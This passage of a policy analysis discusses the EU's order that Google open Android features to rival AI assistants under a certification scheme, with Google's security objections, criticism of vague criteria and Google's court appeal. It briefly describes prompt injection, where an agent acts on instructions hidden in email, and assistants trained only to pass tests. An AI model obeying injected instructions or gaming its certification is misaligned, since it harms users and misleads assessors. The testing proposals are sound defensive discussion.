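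Google's fullest reply comes from Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of its heads of Android security. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, they argue that Google and the phone makers are responsible for keeping devices safe, and that outside companies don't have the same incentives. On the day of the order, Google also said in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that external apps would get powerful permissions without being vetted by phone makers.

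The point about incentives has some merit, since the phone maker and Google may get much of the blame if an assistant drains bank accounts, and they have a platform to protect. But it's close to the argument the Commission rejected in Apple's case, and phone makers have a mixed record of vetting software. They let through the Adups updater, and Google let through Showcase on its own Pixels.

Kleidermacher and Liderman's more specific objections are harder to dismiss. They welcome certification but say it covers too little. Apps can get live input from the microphone, camera and screen without certification, which Google describes as continuous, hidden access that malware authors would covet. The Commission says these apps will have to meet the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google's own services, so their access should be no more hidden than Google's.

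Even so, oddly, the Commission requires an assistant to be certified to operate a banking app but not to watch the screen while the owner uses the app. Much of the alarm over the Doubao phone was about what its assistant could see. The Commission doesn't explain in its questions and answers why watching the screen is exempt.

Google also says that users must be able to bypass certification and grant even screen automation to any app, and it fears that scammers will talk people into doing so. A delay like the one Google imposes on unregistered apps might work for uncertified assistants, but the Commission could regard it as unnecessary friction. Scott Morton warns that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to thwart users' choices. A fair test of a warning would be whether Google accepts the same one for Gemini when the risk is the same.

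The third objection is about who makes the final decision on certification. Kleidermacher and Liderman say that the independent authorities could certify assistants without oversight by Google or the phone makers. Ribera Martínez reads the same measures as letting Google approve those authorities and revoke certifications. Google may mean only that it wouldn't review each approval. It wants outside assessments to inform its decisions, but wants Google and the phone makers to keep authority over approval, suspension and revocation. That would let them respond quickly to a new attack, but it would also let Google decide whether other assistants could compete with Gemini.

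Google's evidence for the size of the threat is less useful. The blog post cites an estimate that scams cost people $442 billion in one year, along with figures on AI-written phishing emails. These show that fraud is a serious problem, but not how much it would increase if outside assistants had the access Gemini has. The evidence on prompt injection is more relevant, but Gemini is vulnerable to it too, as Google warns users.

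Twelve people from outside Google signed the post, which called for closer consultation with security experts. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so they have relevant expertise, but their employers could also gain business from a certification scheme. Apple (2026) had raised similar concerns about the draft in May, including accidental recording by assistants listening for a wake word. Apple also has a stake in the outcome, since Article 6(7) applies to the iPhone.

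Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, rejected Google's warnings the day after the order. Hirst (2026), in *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*, quotes her as saying that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about the privacy of their data. No one could yet promise this about the Android measures, because Google hadn't written the eligibility criteria.

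### Whether the criteria can be tested

Ribera Martínez makes the opposite criticism, that the order leaves Google with too much control. The April draft would have opened the features without this certification scheme. Until a rival is certified, it can't match what Gemini does best, because the five features that now require certification are among the most valuable to a competitor. They let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it.

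The main problem is that the criteria are hard to verify. A regulator can check whether an app has a particular permission by looking at the phone, but two honest assessors could disagree about whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" or has "advanced reasoning capabilities". The criteria about the developer's procedures come close to making access depend on whether Google trusts that developer. In the Apple decision, the Commission had warned that without verifiability a gatekeeper "retains broad discretion to abuse its power".

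Ribera Martínez considers two explanations for the change of approach. The Commission may believe that Google can run the screening without creating further obstacles, which Ribera Martínez thinks is less likely. Or it may have concluded that AI agents pose a different kind of risk from connected devices. The second explanation is reasonable, because an AI agent, unlike a pair of headphones, can read someone's email and act on instructions in it. That difference in risk justifies some kind of assessment, but doesn't explain why Google should write the rules.

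Before the final decision, the free-market think tank network EPICENTER published *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), which proposed giving every app ordinary access and reserving deep access for products certified under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The act sets security requirements for digital products. Google would then have less say over its competitors, but a general security certificate might not cover the risks of AI agents. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that ETSI, a European standards body, published its basic security standard for AI only in December 2025, and that the standard doesn't yet deal with the details of agents.

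Google could still make its criteria more precise. A certification scheme could test phone assistants much as Trajectory Labs tested coding agents, and publish a limit on the share of prompt injection attacks that may succeed. Developers would know what they had to achieve, and another laboratory could repeat the test. Attackers would find new methods, so the test scenarios would need regular updates, and some would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train an assistant just to pass.

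Such a test would be most convincing if Gemini also had to take it. The Commission requires conditions that don't discriminate, but it doesn't say in its questions and answers whether Gemini needs certification. If a rival failed with a score at least as good as Gemini's, Google would have trouble defending the refusal on security grounds.

Ribera Martínez also expects the final order to be harder to enforce than the draft. The draft required Google to provide certain programming interfaces, which outside developers could have tried for themselves. For wake words and some other features, the final order specifies only what rivals must be able to do. This lets Google choose a safer or simpler design, but makes a violation harder to prove. The draft would also have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final order automatically requires a public version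 only of the final report on each feature, so competitors may learn of problems later.

### Whether rivals will use the access

Daring Fireball doubts that the order will achieve much even if Google complies. It says Google will most likely spend years building the new access and no major assistant will adopt it, because it would be available only on Android in the EU. Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines, the software that displays web pages, on iPhones in the EU, but no developer has released one.

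An assistant may be a better prospect, since its developer could add screen automation to an existing app without rebuilding it. The effort also depends on how closely Google's interfaces resemble those available elsewhere. The certification rules for the five features allow some oversight of outside assistants, so Daring Fireball is wrong to claim that the order allows none.

Google might also treat all assistants equally by removing Gemini's special access in the EU. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to share the features its own services can use, so Google might not have to share a feature that none of its services used. Daring Fireball suggests this option but leaves open whether the order permits it. Withdrawing a feature people already use would be unpopular.

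Apple has avoided that problem by not launching its new Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27, a decision that MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) attributes to the same interoperability rules. The delay deprives EU users of the feature without helping rival assistants. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way soon because it wants to sell Siri-equipped phones to Europeans too.

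### Google's court challenge

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it was challenging the Android order and a separate order on search data. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google filed both cases at the General Court in Luxembourg, which hears companies' challenges to Commission decisions.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying that the order would "weaken vital security protections" on Android. Google also maintains that Android is already open to other companies' services, according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

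In the other case, Google must share search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. Google objects on privacy grounds, saying that the data won't be anonymous enough and that people won't have known about or agreed to the sharing. Bethell's warning of "irreversible harm" referred to these searches, which can reveal medical worries or relationship problems, and not to Android assistants, although some headlines combined the two cases. The Commission replies that its order includes several layers of anonymisation and lets Google assess a recipient for serious security and data protection risks before sharing any data.

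Someone who installs Almanac can refuse to let it read the screen, but Google says people cannot refuse to have their past searches included in a shared dataset. The General Court could therefore accept Google's privacy argument about search and still uphold the Android order.

On 8 July 2026 (FSFE, *Legal Corner*, 2026), Apple lost a challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper, but the ruling offers only limited guidance on Google's later challenge. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the General Court ruled Apple's objection to the DMA's interoperability provision inadmissible, so it didn't decide whether the provision was lawful. Google is challenging an order that applies the provision directly to Android, so the court may have more reason to examine it.

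Sood (2026) notes in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* that the Commission hasn't accused Google of violating these requirements; the dispute is about what Google must do next. A court challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Google has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 unless the court orders otherwise.
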